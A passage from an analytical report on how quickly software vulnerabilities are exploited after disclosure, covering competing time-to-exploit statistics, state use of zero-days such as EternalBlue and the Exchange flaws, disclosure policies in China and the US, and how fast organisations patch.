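The proportion of zero-days differs just as much. CIRCL found evidence of exploitation before disclosure for 69 flaws and after disclosure for 2,389, so about 3% of these flaws were zero-days by that measure. Mandiant's figure for 2023 was 70%. Mandiant investigates intrusions, often by capable attackers, while CIRCL collects whatever catalogs and sensors record. Neither figure covers all exploited flaws, because nobody has a complete list of them.

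#### VulnCheck's two measures disagree

Garrity studied the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its catalog in the first half of 2026. Of these, 23.43% had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE record came out, down from 28.93% in 2025. That drop suggests that attackers had become slower, but the median time to exploit fell from 120 to 80 days over the same period, which suggests that they had become faster.

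Both can be true, since one measures the earliest exploitation and the other the median. But the median also depends on the age of the flaws available to exploit. Published CVEs grew by 45% from the previous six months, so attackers had more new flaws to choose from, which could lower the median even if they exploited each flaw no faster. Faster reporting would lower the median too. In the first half of 2026, 79 organisations were the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw, led by Patchstack, which monitors WordPress sites.

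Garrity also provides a count that avoids the problem of old flaws. Of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 within 31 days. The comparable figures were 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The number barely changed, although faster reporting and a larger supply of new flaws should both have pushed it up. The final 2026 figure will be somewhat higher because evidence for the newest flaws is still arriving, but this count is the best evidence against the idea that early exploitation sped up sharply before July 2026.

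#### How one error moved CIRCL's results

Time-to-exploit statistics can depend heavily on what counts as exploitation, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first measurement shows. In it, 40% of the exploitation dates came from Exploit-DB entries that they later reclassified as published code. For flaws with a patch recorded after exploitation, that correction alone cut the median delay from 39.5 to 10.6 days.

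After several more corrections, 455 flaws had usable dates for both exploitation and a patch. The patch came first for 307 of them, by a median of 188 days, and exploitation came first for 59, by a median of 7.6 days. The 188-day median fell to 128 days when Bonhomme and Dulaunoy dropped the flaws whose exploitation date came from a post on the messaging service Telegram.

The median of 7.6 days is close to Mandiant's minus 7 for 2025, but it covers only flaws exploited before a recorded patch, whereas Mandiant's figure is a mean over all the flaws in its data. For 50 of CIRCL's 59 cases, the recorded exploitation date is the date a catalog listed the flaw, and 42 of the patch dates come from Red Hat and may be late.

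#### Time until an exploit is public

Some "time to exploit" statistics measure the time until someone publishes exploit code, whether or not anyone uses it. Householder and colleagues (2020), whose study Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, examined 75,807 CVE numbers and found public exploit code for 3,164, or about 4%. The median time until publication was 2 days and the mean was 91. At least half of the exploits appeared within 2 days, while a minority that took months or years accounted for nearly all of the mean. Both averages are accurate, but a reader who saw only the mean would think that defenders usually had three months.

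Unit 42 matched 11,079 exploits in Exploit-DB to CVE numbers and counted from the patch instead. The mean was 37 days, and 14% of the exploits were published before the patch. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's own median from disclosure to the first published proof of concept was 610 days. Their sample consists of flaws with evidence of real attacks, and their data has no date for an exploit published outside the sources they cover. The typical time to a published exploit is thus two days in one dataset and about 20 months in another.

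### The claim that 28.3% of CVEs are exploited within a day

VulnCheck's *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (Garrity) identified 159 flaws that became known as exploited in the first quarter of 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.3% of these within one day of disclosure, or 45 flaws (The Hacker News, 2025). That percentage covers only flaws known to have been exploited, not all CVEs.

Garrity's introduction made the mistake easy, because it refers to "28.3% of vulnerabilities" just after a sentence about exploited ones. CyberScoop's *VulnCheck spotted 159 actively exploited vulnerabilities in first few months of 2025* began by stating that attackers had exploited nearly a third of vulnerabilities within a day, and mentioned the 159 in the next sentence. By 2026 the qualification had disappeared. AlgeriaTech writes that attackers exploit 28.3% of "all disclosed CVEs" within 24 hours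 and wrongly credits the figure to Mandiant's M-Trends 2026. Claw Times repeats both errors. Both articles also say that the mean time to exploit had fallen from over 700 days to 44 by 2025, although M-Trends puts the 2025 mean at minus 7 days. In Mandiant's series, 44 days is the figure for 2020 and early 2021.

In VulnCheck's data, the number of newly exploited flaws was equal to 2.7% of new CVEs in the second half of 2023 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. If the ratio in early 2025 was between these, the 45 flaws were around half a percent of the CVEs published that quarter, which would make the popular version of the claim about 50 times too high. An organisation acting on that version would try to patch more than a quarter of all new flaws within a day, when about one in 200 needs that speed and most of those are in products the organisation does not own.

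Even with the right denominator, "within a day" is misleading. VulnCheck's figure for all of 2025, 28.93%, counts flaws exploited on or before the day of publication, so many of the 45 were probably zero-days that attackers had been using for some time. The Hacker News also reports that attackers exploited 14 more flaws within a month and another 45 within a year. That leaves 55 that took longer than a year, more than were exploited within a day.

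### Google's figures for 2026

On 30 September 2026 the Google team published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*. According to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, the team counted an average of 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month, so n-days must have risen from about 2.5 to 7. August alone had 22 zero-days. Google attributes most of the growth to quick attacks on n-days and suggests that AI tools may have helped attackers study the patches.

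These figures show how misleading the mean time to exploit can be. The zero-day share fell from 76% to 61%. If n-days were exploited 10 days after the patch and zero-days 20 days before it, as in the earlier example, the mean would rise from about minus 13 days to minus 8. A reader who looked only at the mean would conclude that defenders had gained five days, even though attackers exploited nearly three times as many patched flaws that year.

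However, using 2025 as the baseline may exaggerate the increase in n-days. Mandiant's samples contain about 3.9 n-days a month for 2021–22 and 3.4 for 2023, so 2025 seems to have been an unusually quiet year for them. Compared with 2021–22, the increase is about 80% rather than 180%. If the samples are comparable, the total number of exploited flaws stayed between 10 and 12 a month in all of these years before it jumped in 2026. The number of newly disclosed flaws also more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, which gave attackers many more to choose from.

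A higher count of exploited n-days does not mean a shorter window. If attackers exploit seven n-days a month instead of two or three, but still take 10 days to exploit each one, the window is as long as before. To show that the window had shrunk, Google would need to compare the time to exploit for n-days alone.

### The trend that survives every definition

Whether exploitation got faster depends on the measure. Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell, as did VulnCheck's median and Rapid7's, the latter from 8.5 days. But the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication also fell, when it would be expected to rise if attackers were getting faster, and the number exploited within a month hardly changed. Rapid7's older reports show no steady move towards zero-days either. Among flaws that led to widespread attacks, the share that began as zero-days was 52% in 2021 and 43% in 2022, according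 to Rapid7's *2022 Vulnerability Intelligence Report*, and 53% in 2023 and early 2024, according to its *2024 Attack Intelligence Report*.

Short intervals are not new. Rapid7 found that attackers exploited half of the flaws it studied in 2022 within a week of disclosure. eWeek's *Network Defenders Have About a Week to Patch Flaw, Study Finds* reported delays of 6.5 days for proprietary software and 9.5 for open source. The article calls Apple's system Mac OS X, a name Apple shortened in 2012, so the study is probably at least a decade old. By 2014, easily exploited web flaws already led to mass attacks within hours or days, so Mandiant's figures, which start in 2018, are too late to record that change.

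The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit has risen in every recent count. Google's monthly average grew by about 70% from 2025 to 2026, and VulnCheck's total grew by 10% from one half-year to the next. Rapid7's count of exploited flaws with high severity scores rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. The increases differ in size, and some of this growth comes from more organisations looking for attacks, but the direction is the same whichever date is used as the start of the time to exploit. Defenders therefore have more urgent patches to apply each month, even if the time available for each one has not changed.

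## State-sponsored use of vulnerabilities

Intelligence agencies keep some vulnerabilities secret and use them for years, so the exploit window is negative because attacks begin before a fix exists. State-backed groups also exploit newly disclosed vulnerabilities within hours, before most owners have patched. Secret stockpiles already existed in the early 2000s, so they can't alone explain why the window has narrowed since. Quick attacks on new disclosures could explain it, but the clearest cases involve flaws that almost anyone could exploit.

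### RAND's study of 207 secret exploits

Outsiders rarely get to study a stockpile of exploits. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had details of 207 exploits that a private group, which they give the pseudonym BUSBY, had built or bought between 2002 and 2016. BUSBY withheld another 20 to 30 as too sensitive. Ablon and Bogart treat the collection as a stand-in for a government's because some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for states and states use many of its products.

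For each exploit, three analysts looked for the day BUSBY found the vulnerability and judged it worth exploiting, the day it had a reliable exploit, and the day, if any, when an outsider made the vulnerability public. The first two dates came mostly from BUSBY's code archive and notes. For the third, the analysts searched public databases and mailing lists for 30 to 45 minutes per vulnerability.

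Outsiders had disclosed about 40% of the vulnerabilities by March 2016. Because many of the rest were still secret, Ablon and Bogart estimated the vulnerabilities' lifetimes with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The average time from BUSBY's discovery to public disclosure was 6.9 years, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the vulnerabilities became public within about 18 months, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

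A customer who started using a typical exploit soon after BUSBY finished it could have had several years before anyone released a fix, which would make the exploit window negative by several years. These lifetimes are not themselves exploit windows, because the data do not include whether or when customers used the exploits.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. A low rate favors secrecy, since disclosing a vulnerability protects few people if adversaries are using different ones. However, the estimate fits poorly with the average life of 6.9 years, which would mean losing about 13% a year if vulnerabilities became public at a constant rate. The two estimates cover different sets of exploits, and the 5.7% is a median across years. A government that relied on the lower figure might underestimate the risk by half. That figure also leaves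 out rivals who find the same flaw and keep it secret, and they should worry a government most.

BUSBY took a median of 22 days to build a reliable exploit after finding a vulnerability. It finished almost a third of its exploits within a week and 71% within 31 days, while the slowest took 955 days. These figures are in calendar days, including any time when a researcher had put the work aside, and exclude the search for the vulnerability, which usually took longer. Ablon's slides for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* count 110 cases of memory corruption, the kind of flaw behind many early worms.

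The 22 days are a useful baseline for how long skilled people took to write exploits before AI tools could help. An attacker who has found a flaw by studying its fix is in roughly the same position as a BUSBY researcher who has just found one. If attackers worked at BUSBY's pace, an organisation that patched within a week would have been ahead of about two thirds of the exploits. The comparison is rough because BUSBY's customers paid for reliability, whereas a criminal attacking thousands of machines can use an exploit that often fails.

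### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers. It let the agency run commands on a computer over a network without a password. Former employees described how the agency used it in *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a May 2017 Washington Post report in the Daily Herald.

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years. At first it crashed so many targets that employees called it "EternalBlueScreen", after the blue error screen in Windows, and a senior supervisor had to approve each target. The agency made it more stable over the next few years. One former employee called the resulting intelligence "unreal". Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the agency kept it.

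In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The agency eventually warned Microsoft about EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. Exploitation had begun more than five years before the fix. Adding one such case to Mandiant's 2023 data would have lowered the mean time to exploit from 5 days to about minus 10 days.

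Microsoft rated the fix critical, but nobody told the public that thieves had a working exploit. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, told the Post that the NSA had handled the disclosure properly but that senior officials had failed to stress how serious the flaw was.

The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the fix, the WannaCry worm began using it to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. The worm hit hundreds of thousands of computers, including some at British hospitals and the Russian interior ministry. Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) put the number of affected countries at 150 or more. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP and did not give its remaining users a free fix until 13 May,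 the day after the worm appeared.

NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the fix. Its creators, whom the United States and Britain identified as Russian military hackers, distributed it through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. NotPetya spread within a company's network by using EternalBlue and by logging in to other machines with passwords collected from infected ones, so one unpatched computer could expose many patched ones. US officials put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

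The leak mattered so much because building the exploit had been the hard part. Someone who learns only of a flaw still needs time and skill to write an exploit, but the Post reported that even a novice could have used the leaked tool. The fix had been public for a month when the tool leaked, and anyone could have studied it, yet no mass attack is known from that month. A worm appeared four weeks after the leak. When a flaw is hard to exploit, ordinary organisations may have less to fear from its disclosure than from the publication of a working exploit.

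Once public, an exploit can stay in use for as long as there are unpatched machines. PROFMEX's *An NSA cyber weapon is reportedly being used against American cities*, a copy of a 2019 press report, says that state hackers in North Korea, Russia and China had all used EternalBlue, and that criminals were using it against American towns. Axios' *NSA's rogue hacking tool sparks debate* (2019), published more than two years after the fix, pointed out that updating Windows was enough to stop it.

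### Exchange: one group, then many

An exploit can also spread among state groups without a public leak. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns that Chinese hackers are targeting vulnerabilities in Exchange Server* (2021) reports that in early January 2021 the security firm Volexity found attackers using undisclosed vulnerabilities in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. Microsoft released fixes on 2 March. Its *HAFNIUM targeting Exchange Servers with 0-day exploits* (2021), published the same day, described "limited and targeted attacks" by HAFNIUM, a group that Microsoft believed was sponsored by the Chinese state.

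The attacks soon spread. By 5 March Microsoft was seeing "multiple malicious actors beyond HAFNIUM" attack unpatched servers, according to an update to the post preserved by Vulners (2021). By 10 March the security firm ESET had counted more than ten espionage groups using the flaws. Several had begun between 28 February and the release of the fixes, so they can't have learned of the flaws by studying the patches.

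How the groups learned of the flaws is still unclear. They may have shared the exploit or bought it from the same supplier. Microsoft had also given some security companies details of the flaws in advance so they could prepare protections, and it reportedly investigated whether one of those companies had leaked the details.

For HAFNIUM's chosen targets, the exploit window was about minus two months, meaning that attacks began about two months before the fix. Most victims probably faced their first attack within a few days before or after the fix. Patching did not always end the attackers' access, because many had left behind a web shell, a small program that takes commands through the server's website. In April the FBI obtained a court's permission to delete web shells from hundreds of American servers whose owners had not removed them.

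Sharing of this kind may have become more common. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, a Google review of the previous year's zero-days, report that a growing number of groups linked to China exploit vulnerabilities close to disclosure. They infer that these groups may be developing and sharing exploits faster. If so, an exploit developed by one group could be used against the targets of a dozen others within days. The review gives no measured intervals, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

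### State groups and Log4Shell

Attackers needed little skill and no stockpile of undisclosed vulnerabilities to exploit Log4Shell. On 14 December 2021, four days after the fix, Microsoft reported that groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Turkey were experimenting with the flaw or using it to attack targets.

APT41, which the US government ties to China, was the fastest state-linked group known to have exploited Log4Shell. According to Mandiant, it began within hours of Apache's advisory and later used the flaw to break into the networks of at least two US state governments. APT41 had been attacking state governments since May 2021 through other vulnerabilities, including a zero-day in a program that many states used to track livestock disease. It probably already had a list of targets, and Log4Shell gave it another way into their networks.

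CISA and the FBI reported in November 2022 that hackers sponsored by the Iranian government had entered a US federal agency's network as early as that February, through a VMware Horizon server that still had the Log4j flaw. They installed software to mine cryptocurrency, then moved on to the machine that controlled the network's user accounts. CISA had ordered federal agencies to patch or disconnect such systems by 23 December 2021. The agency therefore had at least seven weeks to patch the server after the fix was released, and the hackers entered more than a month after the deadline.

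Cisco Talos found that North Korea's Lazarus group also attacked energy companies in the United States, Canada and Japan through Horizon servers between February and July 2022. State groups thus exploited the same flaw from hours to more than seven months after the fix.

### React2Shell in December 2025

React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) was a flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, that let a stranger run commands on a server. React's developers disclosed and fixed it on 3 December 2025. Within hours, AWS saw exploitation attempts by groups linked to China, two of which SecurityWeek names as Earth Lamia and Jackpot Panda. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* also describes attempts within hours, some from infrastructure associated with Asian groups.

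Those early reports were of attempted break-ins, many of them against decoys. Google later provided stronger evidence of actual break-ins. According to SecurityWeek, it described at least five more China-linked groups using React2Shell to deliver malware.

Security Affairs quotes Amazon as explaining that several Chinese groups use the same anonymisation networks at the same time. Amazon could therefore link traffic to known infrastructure more confidently than to a particular group. The groups also relied on published proofs of concept, which anyone could use.

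React2Shell is good evidence that state groups now watch for disclosures and act on the same day. It is weaker evidence that they have become faster, because APT41 was exploiting Log4Shell within hours four years earlier. Both flaws were easy to exploit and criminals also attacked them quickly, so the first attacks would probably have come almost as soon without state involvement.

### Who used the zero-days of 2025

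In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* described a campaign that used two zero-days at once. Amazon's decoys had recorded attempts to exploit CVE-2025-5777, a flaw in Citrix systems, before its disclosure. While investigating the same attacker, Amazon found a request aimed at an undocumented part of Cisco's Identity Services Engine, which controls who can join a company's network. The request led to the discovery of CVE-2025-20337, which let an intruder take full control without a password. The attacker had written a back door for the Cisco product that ran only in memory, so it left few traces.

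The attacker used the exploits indiscriminately across the internet, whereas spies usually save zero-days for selected targets. If the attacker had been more selective, the decoys might have recorded nothing. Amazon says that exploitation began before Cisco had released "comprehensive patches across all affected branches", which implies that some versions may have received a fix earlier than others. If so, the exploit window could have been negative for some customers but positive for others who already had a patch.

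AWS infers from the two unpublished exploits and the custom back door that the attacker had ample resources or access to private vulnerability information. It does not name a country, and the description fits a company that sells exploits as well as a state.

Such companies now account for a large share of known zero-days. Charrier and colleagues linked 42 of the 90 zero-days of 2025 to a type of user. The table combines their figures with SecurityWeek's breakdown.

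| Type of user | Firmly attributed | Likely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware vendors and their customers | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| State-sponsored espionage groups | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Groups seeking money | – | – | 9 |
| Unknown | – | – | 48 |

Commercial spyware vendors sell tools for breaking into phones and computers, often to governments. This was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to these vendors than to traditional state groups. States that could not have found a zero-day themselves can now buy access to one, so part of the first row is also state activity.

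Spyware vendors' lead of three over state groups is too small to establish that they used more zero-days, since 48 cases have no known user. Counting vulnerabilities also makes the vendors look more active, because they mostly attack phones and browsers, where one break-in may require a chain of three or more flaws. By comparison, a single flaw is often enough to take over a company's firewall. The vendors may therefore have run fewer operations than the state groups, even if they used more zero-days.

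China accounted for most of the state total. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* gives seven firm attributions to China, and Charrier and colleagues give at least ten when they include likely cases. They counted 12 for China in 2023 and five in 2024. North Korea's count fell from five in 2024 to none in 2025. With numbers this small, one campaign can change a country's total considerably.

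Criminals sometimes have zero-days too. People using the name of the CL0P extortion group demanded money from companies that used Oracle's business software, after months of break-ins. The attackers had exploited at least one flaw by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle released a fix.

### China's 48-hour rule

A government can also learn of vulnerabilities by requiring others to report them. In July 2021 three Chinese ministries and agencies issued a rule, effective 1 September, on vulnerabilities in network products. It covers suppliers, network operators and security researchers, according to the law firm Garrigues. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the rule requires companies doing business in China to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. It also bars researchers from publishing proofs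 of concept, and from publishing details before a patch exists unless they coordinate with both the product's owner and the ministry.

Log4j shows how much notice the rule could give Chinese officials. If Alibaba had told the ministry within 48 hours of emailing Apache on 24 November 2021, officials would have known about one of the most serious flaws in years two weeks before anyone could patch it.

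Alibaba apparently did not report Log4Shell to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in time. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) reports that the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months. The legal basis is unclear from the few published accounts. The penalty shows other companies that reporting a flaw to the software's developers is not enough. It doesn't show that China would have used Log4Shell in secret, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found no attacks in the two weeks before public disclosure.

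#### Whether the reports reach state hackers

Cary and Del Rosso trace a plausible route for these reports to reach Chinese intelligence. The rule requires the ministry to share reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs a vulnerability database and shares its data with partners. These include a military contractor tied to the theft of records from the US health insurer Anthem and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

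In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found signs that China's Ministry of State Security was delaying publication of serious flaws in a separate database, probably so its hackers could use them first. After the company published its findings, the ministry removed the historical data from its website.

CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred vulnerabilities a year in industrial control systems from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso take the drop as further evidence that the industry ministry was not passing reports on to manufacturers, since the entries would otherwise have appeared once the manufacturers released patches. One foreign manufacturer told them that it was reporting its own flaws to the ministry but receiving no reports from it. Still, part of the drop could be due to slow patching, or to researchers who stopped submitting to the voluntary database.

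The evidence that hackers use the reports is weaker. Microsoft saw Chinese groups using more zero-days in the rule's first year and called the rule a "likely" cause, but one year is too little data to show a trend. Google's later counts of 12, 5 and 10 show no steady rise. The Ministry of State Security also has agreements with 151 security companies, whose membership terms require them to supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year between them. Even a clear increase in Chinese zero-days could have come from vulnerabilities those companies supplied.

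The rule may also help defenders. Security companies that received the reports could learn to detect attacks before a patch existed, though Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that companies have such access. Chinese intelligence can probably see some of the reports. It would be surprising if it never used them, although nobody has publicly traced a particular attack to one.

### How the United States decides what to disclose

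US law does not require private researchers to report flaws to the government. The main question in the US is what the government does with vulnerabilities its agencies find or buy. For years the NSA decided this internally. In the spring of 2014 the Obama administration began a process that also included the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Daily Herald. The White House published the rules, known as the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in November 2017.

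Officials weigh a flaw's danger to American systems against its value for spying or police work. Ablon also lists the effects on business and foreign relations. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA until 2014, said that the government reported about 90% of the flaws it found. That share is a poor measure of the risk, since the remaining 10% could include the most powerful flaws, such as the one EternalBlue exploited. The government has since disclosed that it released 39 vulnerabilities through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it kept.

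Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, argued that disclosing every vulnerability would be "unilateral disarmament". The long lifetimes RAND found support his argument, since a secret flaw can remain useful for years and a rival may never find it. But a secret exploit can also be stolen, as EternalBlue was. A government that considers only the chance of rediscovery will miss this risk, and theft can do more damage than rediscovery because the thief gets a finished exploit.

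Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) criticises the NSA for using the disclosure process only when it could no longer prevent a leak. The timing supports this criticism, as a former official told the Post that the tools' intelligence value had already fallen when the administration decided to warn the affected companies. The agency had left Windows users at risk from EternalBlue until it had little to lose by disclosing it.

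The Chinese and US systems differ mainly in whose discoveries they cover. China's rule covers flaws that private companies find and have not yet fixed, while the US process covers only flaws the government already holds. Either government can still learn of a vulnerability and leave it unfixed.

### Attacks missing from the record

Attributing an attack to a state usually depends on evidence that outsiders cannot check. Microsoft based its attribution of HAFNIUM on the group's choice of victims and its methods, but published only part of what it had seen. Companies have good reasons to withhold details, which could expose victims or help attackers hide. Because of this secrecy, several reports may repeat one company's judgement without adding evidence. The attribution of the PHP2Shell firewall breach to China is also hard to check.

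The record is also lopsided because most of these reports come from companies that are American or work closely with Western governments, and they seldom describe Western operations. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* names China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates among the states behind that year's zero-days. Chinese companies do accuse the NSA of break-ins, but their evidence is no easier to check. Western agencies may have used some of the 48 zero-days that Google left unattributed, and they probably used others that Google never counted.

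Even a security company that wanted to report every state operation would miss many. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups were in security appliances and devices at the edge of a network, which usually can't run the software that detects intruders. The EternalBlue exploit worked on ordinary Windows computers, which security companies watch much more closely, but it still went more than five years without public detection.

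## How fast defenders patch

WannaCry appeared 59 days after Microsoft released the fix, and it still infected hundreds of thousands of unpatched computers. A long exploit window protects only owners who patch before attacks begin. The usual measure of patching speed is the half-life, the time owners take to fix half of the vulnerable systems. For critical flaws on internet-facing systems, it was 19 to 30 days in the 2000s. Data for 2025 suggest a half-life of about two weeks for the flaws in CISA's catalog. Owners therefore patch at best somewhat faster than they did in the 2000s, while mass attacks on the flaws that are easiest to exploit now begin within two days of the fix.

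### From OpenSSL to Heartbleed

In July 2002, security consultant Eric Rescorla had early warning of a serious flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts web traffic, so he could measure from the first day how quickly people fixed it. For *Security holes... Who cares?* (Rescorla, 2003), he tracked 891 web servers that he found by searching Google for random dictionary words. Several times a day, he sent each server harmless test messages that showed whether its owner had installed a fix.

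The OpenSSL developers published the flaw and the fix on 30 July. Owners had fixed 16% of the servers after one day, but fewer than a third after two weeks. Patching then almost stopped, and 60% of the servers were still vulnerable on day 27. On 13 September, 45 days after the fix, a worm called Slapper began to exploit the flaw, and a second wave of patching followed. That wave also levelled off, with about a third of the servers still vulnerable. Rescorla concluded that owners fell into three groups of roughly equal size: those who patch when they hear of a flaw, those who wait for an exploit, and those who do nothing.

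A single half-life describes this behaviour badly. Before the worm, the percentage of servers still vulnerable after *t* days was close to

60 + 36*e*<sup>−0.11*t*</sup>

The second term halves about every six days, so the owners who responded did so quickly. The 60 represents the owners who didn't respond. Large hosting companies did much better than people who ran a server or two. At day 27, 15% of the servers at one big host, Verio, were vulnerable, compared with 71% in the smallest groups.

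Qualys, a firm that scans its customers' networks for vulnerabilities, popularised measuring patching speed by half-life, the time it takes to fix half of the vulnerable systems. Its *Laws of Vulnerabilities* series put the half-life of critical flaws on internet-facing systems at 30 days in 2003, 21 in 2004 and 19 in 2005. On internal systems it was 48 days in 2005. A 2009 update put the overall half-life at about 30 days.

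Owners can move much faster when a flaw is famous. Heartbleed, disclosed on 7 April 2014, let strangers read parts of an OpenSSL server's memory. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) estimates that 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites were initially vulnerable. The 100 most visited sites were safe within 48 hours. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and nearly two months after disclosure 3% of the encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable. Operators of vulnerable systems who were emailed by the researchers patched at a rate 47% higher than those who weren't, so some of the delay was probably because operators didn't know their systems were vulnerable. The first attack the researchers found came less than a day after disclosure, before many owners could have acted.

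### What Verizon measured in 2025

According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws from CISA's catalog that scanners detected on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

These figures cover more than 13,000 organisations. Verizon counts each flaw once per organisation, whatever its age, and calls it fully fixed only if the organisation has patched every copy. Organisations had left 16% of the flaws untouched and partly fixed 58%. The 43-day median is measured from when a scanner detects the flaw, which may be long after the fix came out. It must also mainly describe the flaws that organisations fully fixed, since they had not finished fixing most flaws.

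Counting copies one by one gives a kinder picture. Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of individual copies, and Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writing for Qualys, puts the median time from detection to fix at 9 days, no slower than before. Both medians can be right. Suppose an organisation has 20 copies of a flaw, each with a half-life of 9 days, and fixes them independently of one another. The chance that it has fixed all 20 after *t* days is

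(1 − 2<sup>−*t*/9</sup>)<sup>20</sup>

which reaches one half at about day 44. The typical machine is safe in a little over a week, but an intruder needs only the last one.

Qualys's records also show that 63% of copies were still unpatched after a week in 2025, according to SecurityBrief. Verizon puts the share at 35% after 28 days and says it eventually levels off at 9%. Abbasi counts the days from CISA's listing, while Verizon describes them as days since detection. Half of the copies were fixed by roughly day 15, if the same fraction of the remaining copies was fixed each day between those two points. As in 2002, owners who are going to patch mostly do so early. The first week alone would suggest a half-life of 10 or 11 days, while the first four weeks would suggest 18 or 19.

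Defenders did worse in 2025 than in 2024, but better than in 2022. The share still open after 28 days was about 45% in 2022, 27% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Over those years the number of copies in the data grew from 69 million to 527 million, although the number of organisations hardly changed. The median organisation had 16 catalogued flaws to deal with in 2025, up from 11.

Verizon suggests that patching may have a "speed of light", because at least 60% of copies remain unpatched after a week however much organisations invest. Abbasi argues that no extra staff or tools can close the gap without automation, which Qualys sells. But judging by the same figures, organisations fixed about 343 million copies within 28 days in 2025, up 59% from 216 million in 2024, which does not look like a fixed limit. The number of copies fixed is also a poor measure of effort, since one well-run update can fix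 thousands of machines.

AI is unlikely to have caused the decline, because the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Disclosures of new flaws have since risen sharply, so defenders probably have more to patch.

### What a shorter window costs

If the patch half-life is *h* days, the share of systems still unpatched *t* days after the fix is

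2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

The table applies this to four exploit windows. The first three are Mandiant's averages for 2018–19, 2021–22 and 2023, though changes in method probably explain much of the decline across them. The last column uses Rescorla's curve and does not account for the worm.

| Exploit window | Unpatched, half-life 30 days | Unpatched, half-life 5 days | Unpatched, OpenSSL curve of 2002 |
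|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 23% | under 0.1% | 60% |
| 32 days | 48% | 1% | 61% |
| 5 days | 89% | 50% | 81% |
| 1 day | 98% | 87% | 92% |

If half of the remaining unpatched systems are patched every 30 days, shortening the exploit window from 63 days to 5 raises the share of systems still unpatched when attacks begin by 66 percentage points. A further cut to 1 day adds only 9 points, because few systems are patched by day 5.

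An organisation with a half-life of 5 days is hurt more by the later change. It would have patched almost all its systems within a 32-day window and half within a 5-day one, but a one-day window leaves 87% unpatched. In general, halving the window does the most harm when it falls from two half-lives to one, which raises the unpatched share from 25% to 50%. That was the step from 60 days to 30 for slow organisations, and it is the step from 10 days to 5 for fast ones.

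The formula assumes that every unpatched system has the same chance of being fixed each day, which does not match the data from the OpenSSL servers or Qualys's records. Because some owners never patch, the 30-day column is too optimistic at 63 days. The formula also assumes that owners do not patch faster once attacks begin, but many did after Code Red and Slapper. And it treats all systems as equally important, although a sensible owner patches the exposed ones first. Because of these last two assumptions, the table somewhat overstates the damage from slow patching.

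The table also covers only the time before the first attack. Most victims are not hit on the first day, so it matters to them how long their systems stay unpatched after attacks begin. Under the same formula, a system that is unpatched when attacks begin stays that way for another *h*/ln 2 days on average, or 43 days if the half-life is 30 days. Averaged over all systems, including those patched in time, this exposure is about 10 days with a 63-day window and 43 days with no window. With a half-life of 5 days and no window, the average is only 7 days. An organisation that patches this quickly is therefore exposed for less time on average, even when attacks start on the day of the fix, than one with a 30-day half-life and a 63-day window.

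Verizon's data also show that attackers keep exploiting old flaws. Of the 991 catalogued flaws with recorded exploitation in the past year, nearly half were under attack almost every day, and four fifths of that group had CVE numbers from before 2024. The exploit window for those older flaws closed long ago, but installing the fix still stops future attacks. Verizon also found that a flaw's chance of renewed exploitation roughly halves after 30 days without attacks, and after about a year is no higher than for a flaw with no known attacks. Owners who cannot patch everything can use this to decide what to patch first.

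### Why patching takes weeks

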